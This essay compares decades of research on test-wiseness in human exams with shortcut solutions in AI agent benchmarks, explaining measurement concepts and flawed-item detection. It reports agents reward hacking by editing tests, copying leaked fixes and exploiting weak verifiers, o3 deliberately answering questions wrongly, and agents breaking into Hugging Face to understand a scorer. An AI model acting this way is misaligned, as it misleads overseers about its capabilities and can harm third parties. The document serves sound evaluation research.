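# Test-wiseness and shortcut solutions in agentic capability evaluations

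## Test-wiseness, agentic benchmarks and the shortcut problem

Test-wiseness is the ability to score higher by using features of a test or the testing situation, independent of the skill the test is meant to measure. A student who has not studied may still choose the right answer because it is the only option that fits the grammar of the question. Educational researchers have written about test-wiseness since the 1940s, mostly in relation to multiple-choice exams, and have developed ways to find and rewrite the questions that reward it.

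AI developers now have a similar problem with agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a command line or a web browser. An agentic benchmark gives an agent a set of tasks in some environment, and a program or a judging model scores the results. Agents sometimes pass these tasks by copying a published solution or by satisfying a check that is too weak. On one benchmark, an agent that does nothing passes more than a third of the tasks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that decisions about releasing, funding and deploying models rely on such scores.

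### Two definitions and a taxonomy

The psychologist Robert L. Thorndike discussed test-wiseness in a 1951 chapter on the reliability of test scores. He counted it among the lasting, general traits that affect almost any score, whether testers want them to or not. *Constructing a New Theoretical Framework for Test Wiseness* (Nguyen, 2003) quotes his description of the test-wise person as someone comfortable with tests who has "a certain amount of sagacity with regards to tricks of taking them".

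Later researchers most often cite the 1965 definition by Millman, Bishop and Ebel, who called test-wiseness a "capacity to utilize the characteristics and formats of the test", or of the test-taking situation, to receive a high score. They added that it is logically independent of the examinee's knowledge of the subject.

The two definitions have different implications for whether better questions can eliminate test-wiseness. They should if it is mainly a response to badly written questions, but if it is a trait of the examinee, some of it will remain after any rewriting. Nguyen regards the 1965 view as too narrow for this reason, and later researchers mostly treat test-wiseness as an interaction between the examinee and the test.

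The 1965 paper also supplied a taxonomy of six strategies in two groups. Four of them work whoever wrote the test:

- Use of time: working quickly, keeping to a schedule, and leaving stubborn questions for later.
- Avoiding errors: reading the directions closely and checking answers.
- Guessing: deciding whether to guess in light of the scoring rule.
- Deduction: eliminating options known to be wrong, rejecting two options that imply each other, and borrowing information from other questions.

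The other two depend on the person who made the test. An examinee can consider the test maker's intent, for example by answering at the level of sophistication the test maker expects, or use cues, which are features of a question that help someone pass without the target skill. For example, the test maker's correct options may tend to be longer than the rest.

A test-wise examinee knows when to guess, though the guess itself may still be luck. Suppose a question has four options, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses a third of a point. A blind guess has an expected value of 1/4 − (3/4 × 1/3) = 0, so it gains nothing on average. If the examinee can rule out one option, a guess among the other three has an expected value of 1/3 − (2/3 × 1/3) = 1/9, so the examinee should guess.

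Not everything in the taxonomy threatens a test. Managing time well and reading the directions mostly remove obstacles to showing what one knows. Efficiency seems to play a similar role for agents. Kirgis and colleagues report that small gains in efficiency produce large differences in accuracy when time limits cut attempts short. Whether efficiency counts as part of the skill depends on what the benchmark's designers set out to measure. Cue use is more serious because it can produce a correct answer without any of the skill.

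The claim of logical independence also has a weakness because, as Nguyen notes, an examinee who eliminates wrong options by deduction must already know something about the subject. Similarly, an agent must be good at searching code to find a leaked solution in a large codebase, even if the task was meant to measure something else.

### The parts of an item and of an agentic task

A multiple-choice item has a stem, which poses the question, and a set of options. The correct option is the key, and the others are distractors, which the item writer includes to attract people who lack the skill being tested. One item from Allan's 1992 test of test-wiseness has the stem "Mr. Brown's dismissal caused the union's Grievance Committee to" and the options "complaint", "protest", "angry" and "dismissed". Only "protest" fits the grammar, so a test-taker can identify the key without knowing anything about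 Mr. Brown.

In *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness and the English Listening Test Scores*, Tsuchihira (2008) gave 67 Japanese university students Allan's test of test-wiseness and a listening test from the TOEFL, an exam in English as a foreign language. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.38, so one accounts for about 15% of the variation in the other. This is weak evidence that test-wiseness raised the listening scores. The test-wiseness test had low internal consistency in this group (0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and Tsuchihira acknowledges that students who read English better may have understood its items better.

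An agentic task has more parts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, sketches a task in which an agent must repair a login system that lets people in when the password field is empty. A slightly filled-out version shows how the parts fit together:

- The instructions consist of a bug report: users can log in without a password, and the agent should fix this.
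- The environment is an isolated copy of the project, with its source code, its existing tests and perhaps a record of past changes.
- The tools let the agent read files, edit them and run commands.
- The trajectory is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and observations. Here the agent might read the login code, reproduce the fault, change a condition and rerun the tests.
- The verifier decides whether the agent has passed. It runs two new tests, one with an empty password and one with a missing password, and then the project's existing tests.

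This login task tests the ability to diagnose and repair a fault in unfamiliar code. The pass rule follows SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software bugs, where a solution must make the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed. The second condition is necessary because a patch that refused every login would pass the two new tests, and only an existing test of a successful login would expose it.

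The verifier in this example checks the final state of the code and ignores the trajectory. This is the usual arrangement, and it avoids penalising unusual but valid ways to fix a bug. However, the verifier cannot distinguish a fix the agent worked out from one it copied. Kirgis and colleagues use this kind of task to show that a successful bug fix might reflect understanding, or might be a patch the agent took from the project's history.

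### Skills, shortcuts and unearned passes

Psychometricians use the term construct-irrelevant variance for differences in scores that come from something other than the target skill, which they call the construct. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), divided it into two kinds. Irrelevant difficulty lowers scores, as when a history test demands so much reading that weak readers fail it. Irrelevant easiness raises them, either because extraneous clues give the answer away or because some examinees already know the specific material. Messick applied these ideas to performance assessments and realistic simulations as well as to conventional tests, so they extend fairly easily to agents.

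A shortcut is a way to pass a task without using the target skill. In the login task, copying a later, corrected version of the code from the version history would be a shortcut. So would writing code that recognises the exact inputs in the verifier's tests but leaves the fault in place.

A degenerate policy is a general way of acting that passes many tasks by shortcuts. The clearest example comes from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests such as changes to airline bookings. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and decline. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, although it could not look anything up or interpret a ticket rule. An agent built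 on GPT-4o passed 35%.

Zhu and colleagues describe two conditions that a sound task must meet. Task validity requires that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the target skill. Outcome validity requires that the verifier reports success if and only if the agent has succeeded. A task would lack task validity if the agent could access a corrected copy of the login code, and it would lack outcome validity if its tests missed an important case, because a wrong patch could pass them.

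An unearned pass is one that the verifier grants even though the agent did not show the target skill, regardless of the agent's motive. For example, the do-nothing agent's passes on τ-bench are unearned, even though it has no plan to exploit the benchmark.

Reward hacking is a narrower term for raising the measured score by exploiting how it is computed instead of doing the intended task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed scoring rules from reasonable rules in environments with gaps that let an agent bypass the challenge, but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) apply the label only when the trajectory shows a concrete mechanism for evading or misleading the evaluation, a knowing choice to use it (unless the act is deceptive in itself), and a connection to the grade. If any of these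 is missing, they still count the pass as unearned, but not as reward hacking.

In one of their examples, an agent claimed to have verified facts about a work of art that were not on the web page it fetched. The agent probably made the details up, but nothing in the trajectory suggests that it was trying to exploit a weakness in the grading. In another, an agent wrote all seven tests that the task asked for, and they worked, but it put them in a new file when the grading criteria required an existing one. This second case fits the category less well, because writing seven working tests looks a lot like the target skill, and the agent's mistake concerned an instruction about where to put them.

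An agent can also take a shortcut without breaking any stated rule. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to add a feature to OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The task was based on a real change to public code. The agent found that change in the project's public history and submitted the same files. The rules did not forbid this, but the agent had not diagnosed or built anything independently.

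Whether such a pass is unearned depends on what skill the benchmark is meant to measure. A professional programmer who found that someone had already fixed a bug would be right to use the fix. Searching for an existing fix is part of the skill if the designers want to know whether an agent can get bugs fixed by any legitimate means, but irrelevant if they want to know whether it can diagnose faults. Messick warned that this distinction is contentious in human testing too, where communication skill is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but clearly relevant to a broader test of mathematical power.

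### Guessing, memorised answers and awareness of being tested

A blind guess on a four-option item succeeds a quarter of the time, and psychometricians treat these successes as a threat to validity. *Investigating Guessing Strategies and Their Success Rates* describes a direct way to study the problem, in which researchers at the University of North Carolina gave real medical school questions to office staff. Blind luck matters less in the login task, since a random edit will almost never repair the code.

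Averaging over many attempts reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the effect of a shortcut such as a leaked solution, which is available on every attempt. *Design*, a chapter in Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI measurement, distinguishes random measurement error from unintended but systematic threats to validity, and both of these from deliberate manipulation.

Memorised test content is a different source of unearned passes. If a benchmark's answers were in a model's training data, the model may be able to reproduce them without any clue from the task. This resembles Messick's example of a reading passage that some examinees already know well. Looking up the answer during the test is a separate problem. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found agents doing this on Cybench, a benchmark made from past hacking competitions. The agents searched online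 for published walkthroughs of the tasks and in some cases retrieved the secret string that counts as the answer. Such a search appears in the trajectory, but recall from training may leave no visible trace, so the two probably call for different detection methods.

Awareness of being tested is also a separate concept. It is a belief about the situation, and a model can act on it to raise or lower its score. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions and should therefore answer some of them wrongly, which would make its score an underestimate. By contrast, the do-nothing agent on τ-bench scores well without any awareness. The ideas overlap when an agent works out what a verifier is likely to check, which is close to what Millman, Bishop and Ebel called considering the test maker's intent.

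### What a pass rate adds together

A benchmark's pass rate combines two quantities:

P(pass) = P(skill used and pass) + P(skill not used and pass)

Each term is the product of how often the agent works in that way and how often it then passes:

P(pass) = P(skill used) × P(pass | skill used) + P(skill not used) × P(pass | skill not used)

The vertical bar means "given that". The following invented example shows two agents attempting the same 100 tasks.

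| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the agent used the skill | 60 | 30 |
| Passes among those tasks | 57 | 28 |
| Tasks on which it did not use the skill | 40 | 70 |
| Passes among those tasks | 3 | 32 |
| Pass rate | 60% | 60% |

Both agents score 60%, but A earned 57 of its passes and B earned 28. Luo and colleagues call the unearned share of all passes the integrity gap. It is 5% for A and 53% for B. Rankings can also be wrong, since a third agent that took no shortcuts and earned 48 passes would finish 12 points behind B despite showing the skill far more often.

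The decomposition measures the skill an agent used, which may be less than the skill it has. If the benchmark's maintainers closed every shortcut, B's score might drop to 28%, or it might drop much less, because B may be able to solve some of the tasks on which it copied an answer. An unearned pass doesn't show whether the agent could have solved the task.

The pass rate also doesn't show the opposite error, in which an agent uses the skill but fails. In the table, this happens to A three times and to B twice. Some of these failures are mistakes by the agent, and others come from a verifier that is too strict. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

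The probability of passing without the skill is hard to measure, because someone has to establish separately whether the skill was present. *SkillEval* (2026) approximates it for ordinary question-answering by estimating which skills a language model has mastered from its pattern of answers across thousands of items. One problem about trading books required two skills, following a sequence of events and keeping track of who holds which object. Models judged to have mastered both solved it 74% of the time, and models judged to have mastered only one solved it 22–33% of the time. Those successes may include lucky guesses and partial skill as well as shortcuts, and some may reflect errors in the estimates of mastery. Even so, the figures suggest that models can pass without the required skills often enough to matter.

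A verifier reports only the sum of the two terms. Educational testers have faced the same limitation for decades, and their methods for finding flawed items are largely attempts to estimate the second term or find the items that contribute to it. Testers remove the material an examinee should need, study which examinees choose which wrong options, and check whether stronger examinees do better on each item.

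The case for trying these methods on agents rests partly on documented links. Kirgis and colleagues already apply classical ideas about validity to agentic benchmarks, and Truong, Goodman and colleagues argue in *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (2026) that human assessment and AI evaluation share the problem of measuring a capability that changes over time. The more specific comparison between test-wiseness and agents' shortcuts is an inference from two separate literatures. It could fail in places, because an agentic task has no distractors to analyse and an agent can alter the environment it works in. Which methods for finding flawed items still work under these conditions is an open question.

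## Cues that give away answers, and their counterparts in agent tasks

*A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls*, a guide for medical teachers, points out that people who write multiple-choice items tend to pay more attention to the key than to the distractors. They do so because the key has to be defensible, while the distractors only have to be wrong. Many of the cues that test-wise examinees use result from this difference in attention.

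### Seven common cues

The items below come from an exam on the history of Varland, an invented country. Nobody can know the answers, but a test-wise reader should get most of them right.

1. Longest option. "Why did the Varlandic parliament move inland in 1742?" The options are "disease", "a fire", "cheaper land" and "to put it out of range of naval guns while keeping it on the main grain road". The writer has qualified the key until nobody can dispute it and has taken no such trouble over the distractors.
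2. Word shared by stem and key. "What did the Harbour Tax of 1750 pay for?" The options are "a cathedral", "a census", "new harbour walls" and "a standing army".
3. Absolute terms. "What do we know about Varlandic guilds?" They "never admitted women", "always elected their masters", "usually set the price of bread" or "paid no taxes whatsoever". One exception is enough to refute an absolute statement, so the hedged option is the safest choice.
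4. Similar or overlapping options. "What caused the revolt of 1768?" The options are "hunger", "a shortage of food", "famine" and "a new coinage". Only one option can be right, so the three that mean much the same thing rule each other out.
5. Convergence. "What did the Varlandic flag look like?" The options are "a red cross on white", "a red star on white", "a red cross on blue" and "a green cross on white". The writer made each distractor by changing one feature of the key, so the key is the option that has most in common with the others.
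6. Grammatical mismatch. "The first head of the Varlandic Academy was an" is followed by "botanist", "priest", "astronomer" and "merchant".
7. One item answering another. "In which year did the Varlandic parliament move inland?" The first item has already given the date.

Overlap can also have the opposite effect. In an example from the guide for medical teachers, three of five options state that a patient's blood sugar is low, high or normal. One of the three must be true, so the examinee can ignore the other two.

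Convergence differs from the other cues because the item may contain no mistake. Good distractors resemble the key to tempt people, and this resemblance gives the key away. *Effects of Test-Wiseness upon Performance on the Test of English* (Yang, 2000) describes how Smith tested the idea by showing adults the options of multiple-choice items without the stems. They picked the key more often than chance.

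### How researchers measured cue use

To measure cue use, a researcher needs items that examinees can't answer in any other way. Gibb built the first comprehensive test of this kind in 1964. According to Yang, it had 70 items about unfamiliar history, ten for each of seven cues. Five of these appear in the list above: length, shared words, absolute terms, grammar and one item answering another. The other two were absurd distractors and a correct answer worded more precisely than the other options.

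Gibb gave the test to 193 college students, 101 of whom had received training. The trained students scored significantly higher, so cue use appears to be something that people can learn. Gibb also reported how consistently the items measured it, using a statistic called KR-20:

KR-20 = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p)/s²)

k is the number of items, p is the share of examinees who answer a given item correctly, and s² is the variance of the total scores. If the same people tend to succeed across items, total scores spread out and the statistic approaches 1. It was 0.90 in the trained group and 0.72 in the untrained group.

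In *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students*, Harvill (1985) developed a shorter test with medical content. Each of its two forms had 24 items, four for each of six cues: similar options, convergence, length, shared words, one item answering another, and the umbrella term, which is an option broad enough to include the others. The 39 entering medical students who took both forms averaged 64% on one and 66% on the other.

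Reliability (KR-20) was 0.79 for the two forms combined and 0.65 for each form alone. The formula for doubling the length of a test predicts almost exactly this increase (2 × 0.65 / 1.65 = 0.79), so the combined figure is higher because there are more items. A single form is a fairly rough measure of one person's test-wiseness, and four items per cue are too few to conclude much about any one cue. Harvill also doubted whether the convergence items should stay in the test.

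The evidence that the instrument measures test-wiseness is moderate. Nursing and medical students improved after instruction in test-taking skills, as one would expect if it does. Scores also correlated with course grades, but this is harder to interpret because test-wiseness may have raised the grades, or stronger students may have done better on both.

Rogers and Bateson found a much lower internal consistency, 0.37, on a 24-item test of four strategies taken by 936 Canadian high-school students. Yang attributes low values like this partly to the small number of items and partly to educated guessing, in which examinees rule out an option or two and then choose at random. Consistency may also be low because test-wiseness is several separate skills, so someone who notices grammatical slips may not notice convergence.

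Coding agents have a close equivalent of Gibb's test. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. They told agents to follow the instructions, so an agent can pass only by a shortcut. In both designs, almost all passes come from shortcuts or luck rather than the target skill, because Gibb's examinees could not know the history and these agents cannot legitimately satisfy the tests.

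However, Gibb measured whether students could use cues when trying to score well, while Zhong and colleagues measured whether agents would take shortcuts against instructions. How often agents did so depended heavily on the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks based on SWE-bench, where it worked with several tools across many files, but only 2.9% of those based on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. The type of shortcut also varied by model. On one version of the SWE-bench tasks, Claude models mainly edited the tests, whereas GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. These results fit the view that test-wiseness depends on both the examinee and the test, and they mean that an agent's behaviour on one benchmark is a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

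### How much flawed items change scores

The most direct evidence comes from matched pairs of items. Pham, Besanko and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, wrote 100 medical questions in two versions, one sound and one with a deliberate flaw. They tested ten kinds of flaw in a mock exam with 263 students, each of whom saw the flawed version of half the questions and the sound version of the other half. After discarding two faulty pairs, they compared the share of correct answers:

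| Flaw | Sound version | Flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| Key is the longest option | 62% | 66% |
| Clue from a medical term named after a person | 63% | 71% |
| Implausible distractors | 47% | 51% |
| Negatively phrased question | 50% | 61% |
| Central idea in the options instead of the stem | 64% | 51% |

The other five flaws made no significant difference, including a pair of similar options, which the researchers had expected to help students. They had also expected negative phrasing to make questions harder, but it made them easier. They count only four of their ten predictions as confirmed. The longest-option result is fragile, since it barely reaches the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.047) and they did not correct for testing ten flaws.

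A gain of four points on an item is small, but flaws are common. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* reports that only 29% of 1,925 items from 46 course exams had no flaw. Among the multiple-choice items, the key was the longest option in 21%, a grammatical clue appeared in 15%, and absolute terms appeared in 6%. The 21% is meaningful only in comparison with chance, which would make the key the longest option about a quarter of the time in a four-option exam.

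Flaws can also hurt students. Pham and colleagues cite an earlier finding that up to 10–15% of the students who failed an exam would have passed if the examiners had removed the flawed items. A flawed test may therefore reward test-wise students while penalising others, and the average score can hide both effects.

Professionally written exams have similar problems. Yang asked two judges to identify items in a TOEFL practice test that were open to test-wiseness, and checked their choices against the answers of 390 Chinese candidates. The two methods together flagged 48–64% of the items in the listening and reading sections, and candidates scored higher on these items than on the rest. This is weaker evidence than the matched pairs, since the flagged items may have been easier. On some of them, test-wiseness also helped only candidates who knew enough English to recognise a distractor as absurd,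 so those items still partly tested English.

Some questions in Spain's entrance exam for medical specialists contain cues that can help test-takers guess the answer. *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties* reports that around 20% of items had flaws related to test-wiseness in the later years of the 2009–2013 period. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón et al., 2026) examines 839 four-option items from the January 2026 exam and its counterparts in nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Always choosing the longest option gave the right answer on 34.6% of them.

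These exams award three points for a correct answer and deduct one for a wrong answer, so blind guessing again gains nothing on average. But always choosing the longest option yields (3 × 0.346) − 0.654 = 0.38 points per item. On a 200-item paper, someone who knew nothing could expect about 77 of the 600 available points using this strategy.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues also gave the items to GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models in 12 configurations. The best configuration answered 94.8% correctly, and the researchers found no clear association between surface cues and the models' success. On about 81% of the items, all 12 configurations were correct, which left little variation to explain. A model that can answer a question without a cue gains little from one, so the classic cues probably add little to strong models' scores on exams like these, though agentic benchmarks offer other shortcuts.

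### Eight flaws in agentic benchmarks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, reviewed reported cases of reward hacking and sorted the underlying design flaws into eight classes. They built the classes into BenchJack, an automated auditor that found flaws in all ten of the benchmarks they examined. The classes, with one example of each, are:

- Poor isolation: the agent and the verifier share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect its own grading. SWE-bench Verified runs the agent's code and the tests in the same container (a sealed-off software environment) and restores only some of the files before testing.
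- Answers shipped with the test: the agent can reach the reference solutions. NetArena, a benchmark about managing networks, includes the answers to 5,000 of its questions in its public code.
- Agent input executed by the evaluator: the grading program runs text from the agent as code when it should treat it as data. Wang and colleagues found this in the database tasks of AgentBench, a collection of varied agent tasks.
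- Judges open to injected text: a judging model may read the agent's answer as instructions. WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, inserts the answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it begins and ends.
- Weak string matching: the verifier looks for an expected word or number anywhere in the answer. On some WebArena tasks, a long answer can pass because the right value is somewhere in it.
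- Gaps in scoring logic: the verifier checks something easier than what its designers intended. In MLE-bench, which consists of machine-learning competitions, an error during scoring produces a missing score, and the later steps do not treat this as a failure.
- Trust in untrusted output: the verifier accepts a result that the agent could have written. FrontierSWE, a set of difficult programming tasks, takes its final score from a file in a folder that the agent can edit.
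- Excessive permissions: the agent has powers that the task does not require. The database tasks in AgentBench run with administrator rights and with access to controls on the host machine.

The classes overlap. Wang and colleagues use SWE-bench Verified as their example of poor isolation, but elsewhere they list its main flaw as trust in untrusted output. Both descriptions are accurate because the verifier accepts test results from an environment that the agent can change.

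The table below pairs each class with the nearest cueing flaw. The pairings are inferences, since Wang and colleagues derived their classes from a computer-security perspective.

| BenchJack flaw class | Nearest cueing flaw | How well the pairing fits |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | None | No human counterpart: an examinee cannot change how the marking works |
| Answers shipped with the test | One item answering another | Partly: both put an answer within reach, but a full set of answers is more like a stolen key |
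| Agent input executed by the evaluator | None | No human counterpart |
| Judges open to injected text | None | No close human counterpart: bluffing an essay marker is a distant relative |
| Weak string matching | Umbrella term | Fairly well: a broad answer earns credit because it includes the right one |
| Gaps in scoring logic | Absurd distractors | Partly: the item demands less than its writer intended |
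| Trust in untrusted output | None | No human counterpart in an ordinary exam, where examinees do not report their own marks |
| Excessive permissions | None | No human counterpart: this mainly makes the other flaws easier to exploit |

Only three of the eight classes have a reasonable match. Matching in the other direction works no better, because the cues of length, grammar, convergence and similarity between options all depend on a list of options, which agentic tasks usually lack.

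Two of the classic cues carry over to agent tasks. A bug report that names the faulty function resembles a question stem that shares a word with the correct answer, because it points the agent to the right place before any diagnosis. One task can also give away the answer to another if both come from the same software project at different dates. The later copy of the code will normally contain the fix that the earlier task asks for, so an agent that could see both copies would not have to work out the fix itself.

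### Where the analogy breaks down

The match is poor mainly because an examinee can only notice cues printed on the page, while an agent can search for cues the designers never meant to show it and retrieve files from elsewhere. It may even be able to change the grading.

These abilities affect how much a flaw can raise a score. A cue usually makes one answer more likely to be correct. The longest option in the Spanish exams was still wrong about two-thirds of the time, and Pham and colleagues found gains of 4–8 points from the cues that worked. An agent with access to the grading program, however, can determine its own result. Wang and colleagues also found that most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, whereas a badly worded distractor affects only its own item. A designer who checked tasks one at a time could easily overlook a flaw in the program that grades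 them all.

However, the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The students in the mock exam were answering normally, and many may not have noticed the cues, whereas BenchJack was looking for the most damaging exploit it could find. Its results indicate how far a score could rise, and ordinary agents' scores may rise much less.

Leaked answers fit the idea of a cue least well. An agent that finds a published solution, as in the OpenLibrary and Cybench cases, obtains the answer itself, whereas a cue only hints at it. The human equivalent is a student who gets the answer key before the exam, which testers would treat as a security breach. Rewriting an item can remove a cue, but it fixes a leak only if the correct answer also changes.

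Changing the grading is even further from what Millman, Bishop and Ebel meant by test-wiseness. All the strategies in their taxonomy are ways of answering or of managing one's time, although their definition mentions the test-taking situation, a phrase that could be stretched to cover the software around a task. A student who alters the mark sheet is tampering with the exam, and educational testers have never needed to judge an item by whether it prevents this.

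### Knowing how the scoring works

Knowing how a test is scored helps both examinees and agents, and an agent may be able to read the scoring code itself. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* by Von Arx, Chan and Barnes. It reported that OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench and 0.7% of its runs on HCAST. RE-Bench consists of a few open-ended machine learning research problems, and agents can generally see the code that scores them. HCAST is a much larger and more varied set of software tasks, and its scoring is usually hidden.

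This suggests that visible scoring encourages reward hacking, but the two benchmarks differ in other ways. In RE-Bench, the agent has to push a number as high as it can, so it always has a reason to keep looking for improvements, while many HCAST tasks have a definite end point. RE-Bench also has so few tasks that one or two with obvious loopholes could account for much of its reward hacking rate. To isolate the effect of visible scoring, researchers would have to run the same tasks with the scoring code visible and then hidden.

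Zhong and colleagues did something close to this with their impossible tasks. When they hid the tests, successful cheating fell to nearly zero. But an agent can hardly satisfy a contradictory test that it can't see, so the agents may have been just as willing to take a shortcut but unable to find one. Hiding the tests also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored that performance and stopped them from cheating by editing the tests, but they could still write code that recognised specific test cases.

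*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives better evidence about the effect of knowing the scoring rule. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. When the instructions stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when this statement was omitted.

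The two groups also differed in that the agents given the sentence worked alone, while the others worked in teams with an empty shared record. This probably doesn't explain the result, since only 7% of agents cheated in a separate experiment where they worked alone without the sentence. Why the sentence had such a large effect is less clear. It told agents how the scoring worked, but they may also have taken it as permission, which is the interpretation Vaid favours for the experiments as a whole. An exam candidate told that only the final answer counts might take it either way.

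Agents sometimes go to great lengths to learn how a test maker will score them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents had already worked out how to generate the secret strings that counted as answers, and that they seemed to attack mainly to understand the scorer and less to steal answer keys. This account of the motive is tentative, because METR relied heavily on AI tools that it describes as often unreliable to analyse the records.

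The agents had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts to see whether they had obtained each string in the intended way. This is a clear case of considering the test maker's intent, but the conclusion was mistaken. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented the check and that the strings the agents already had would have passed.

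## Reading questions answered without the passage

A list of known cues only helps testers find the kinds of cue that someone has already noticed. Reading tests allow a more general check, because examinees should need the passage to answer each question. A researcher can give people the questions without the passage and count how many they answer correctly. This can expose a flawed question even if the researcher does not know what gives the answer away.

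Passage dependence is the extent to which answering a reading question requires reading its passage. Researchers measure it by comparing the scores of people who haven't seen the passage with the score expected from blind guessing and with the scores of people who have seen it. If people score above chance without the passage, they must be getting help from the wording of the questions or from what they already know. The difference between scores with and without the passage indicates how much reading it helps.

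### Scores with the passage removed

Researchers raised the problem in the 1930s, and *Passage Dependence of Multiple-Choice Items in Reading Comprehension* (Liang, 2019) reviews the experiments that followed. In 1964, Preston gave 128 college freshmen 30 questions without the passages. Each question had five options, so blind guessing would produce six correct answers on average. The freshmen averaged 8.34, which is significantly better than chance but fewer than three additional correct answers.

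Tuinman's much larger study of 1973–74 found a bigger effect. He gave five major reading tests to 9,451 pupils in grades 4 to 6, both with and without the passages. Without the passages, average scores ranged from 32% to 50%, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

Katz, Lautenschlager, Blackburn and Harris found in *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* (1990) that undergraduates who did not see the passages still scored well above chance on reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam. Some of them had 15 minutes of coaching first, but Liang reports that it made no significant difference. Students with higher verbal SAT scores did better without the passages, and questions that were hard in the normal exam tended to be hard without the passages too. The revised SAT that the College Board introduced in 1994 had the same problem. Katz, Johnson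 and Pohl tested two forms of it in *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* (1999) and classed more than 60% of the questions as flawed.

These studies show how well people can answer questions without the passage, but not whether this ability affects scores on a normal test. Keenan and Betjemann's 2006 study examined both for the Gray Oral Reading Test, which clinicians use to assess children's reading. Undergraduates who had not seen the passages did better than chance on 86% of its questions. Children with a reading disability did as well as other children on these questions, and worse only on those that required the passage. A clinician who relied on the total score could therefore miss a child's disability.

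The test's comprehension questions have since changed. PAR, which sells the current edition, reports that studies show the new questions are passage dependent, and adds that their open-ended format ensures this. The studies are better evidence than the format. In 2017, Charland and colleagues gave 39 undergraduates three reading tests without the passages, and the students beat chance on the open-ended questions as well as the multiple-choice ones. Beating chance is easy on open-ended questions, since someone guessing blindly would get almost none right, but the result still shows that removing the answer options doesn't guarantee passage dependence.

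Some researchers have removed the questions too, leaving only the options. This separates cues in the options, such as length and convergence, from help that depends on the question. Sparfeldt and colleagues (2012) did this with 764 fourth graders, using material from a reading test, the Progress in International Reading Literacy Study (PIRLS). With questions but no text, the children beat chance on an informational text but not on two stories. With only the options, they did not beat chance on any of the texts.

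Schroeder and Tiffin-Richards (2014), in *Kognitive Verarbeitung von Leseverständnisitems mit und ohne Text*, ran a similar experiment with 366 pupils in Berlin, most of them in ninth grade. All took a normal 35-question test and then a parallel version, which had no texts for about half of them and neither texts nor questions for the rest.

| What pupils saw | Average score out of 35 | Share correct | Internal consistency |
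|---|---|---|---|
| Text, questions and options | 16.81 | 48% | 0.84 |
| Questions and options | 11.97 | 34% | 0.49 |
| Options only | 9.44 | 27% | 0.17 |
| Chance | 8.75 | 25% | |

With the options alone, the share of correct answers was only two percentage points above chance, and adding the questions raised it by another seven. Cues in the options alone therefore seem weak in these reading tests, unlike in the Spanish medical exams, where option length was a useful cue. The pupils without texts kept about 40% of their advantage over chance on the normal test: (11.97 − 8.75) / (16.81 − 8.75) = 0.40. This figure is approximate because the two versions used different questions.

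Question writers can reduce the problem. *STARC* (2020) compared four-option questions from RACE, a widely used collection, with those from OneStopQA, whose creators wrote them using a structured method. People who had not read the passages scored 39.5% on RACE and 32.1% on OneStopQA. Chance is 25%, so the excess over chance was about half as large on OneStopQA. *PoTeC*, a collection of eye-tracking data from people reading German scientific texts, also includes questions about those texts. People who answered them online without the texts scored close to chance, including those with relevant expertise.

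### Two indices, worked on the same items

An average can hide large differences between questions, so researchers also calculate passage dependence for each item. Pyrczak proposed an index in 1972 that compares performance without the passage to chance:

I = Pe − Pm

Pe is the share of examinees who would answer correctly by chance, and Pm is the share who answer correctly without the passage. A negative value means examinees do better than chance on the question without reading the passage.

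Tuinman objected that this ignores how people perform when they have the passage. His alternative, the Passage Dependence Index, compares the two conditions:

PDI = 1 − p(out) / p(in)

p(out) is the share of correct answers without the passage and p(in) is the share with it. A higher value means that the question depends more on the passage.

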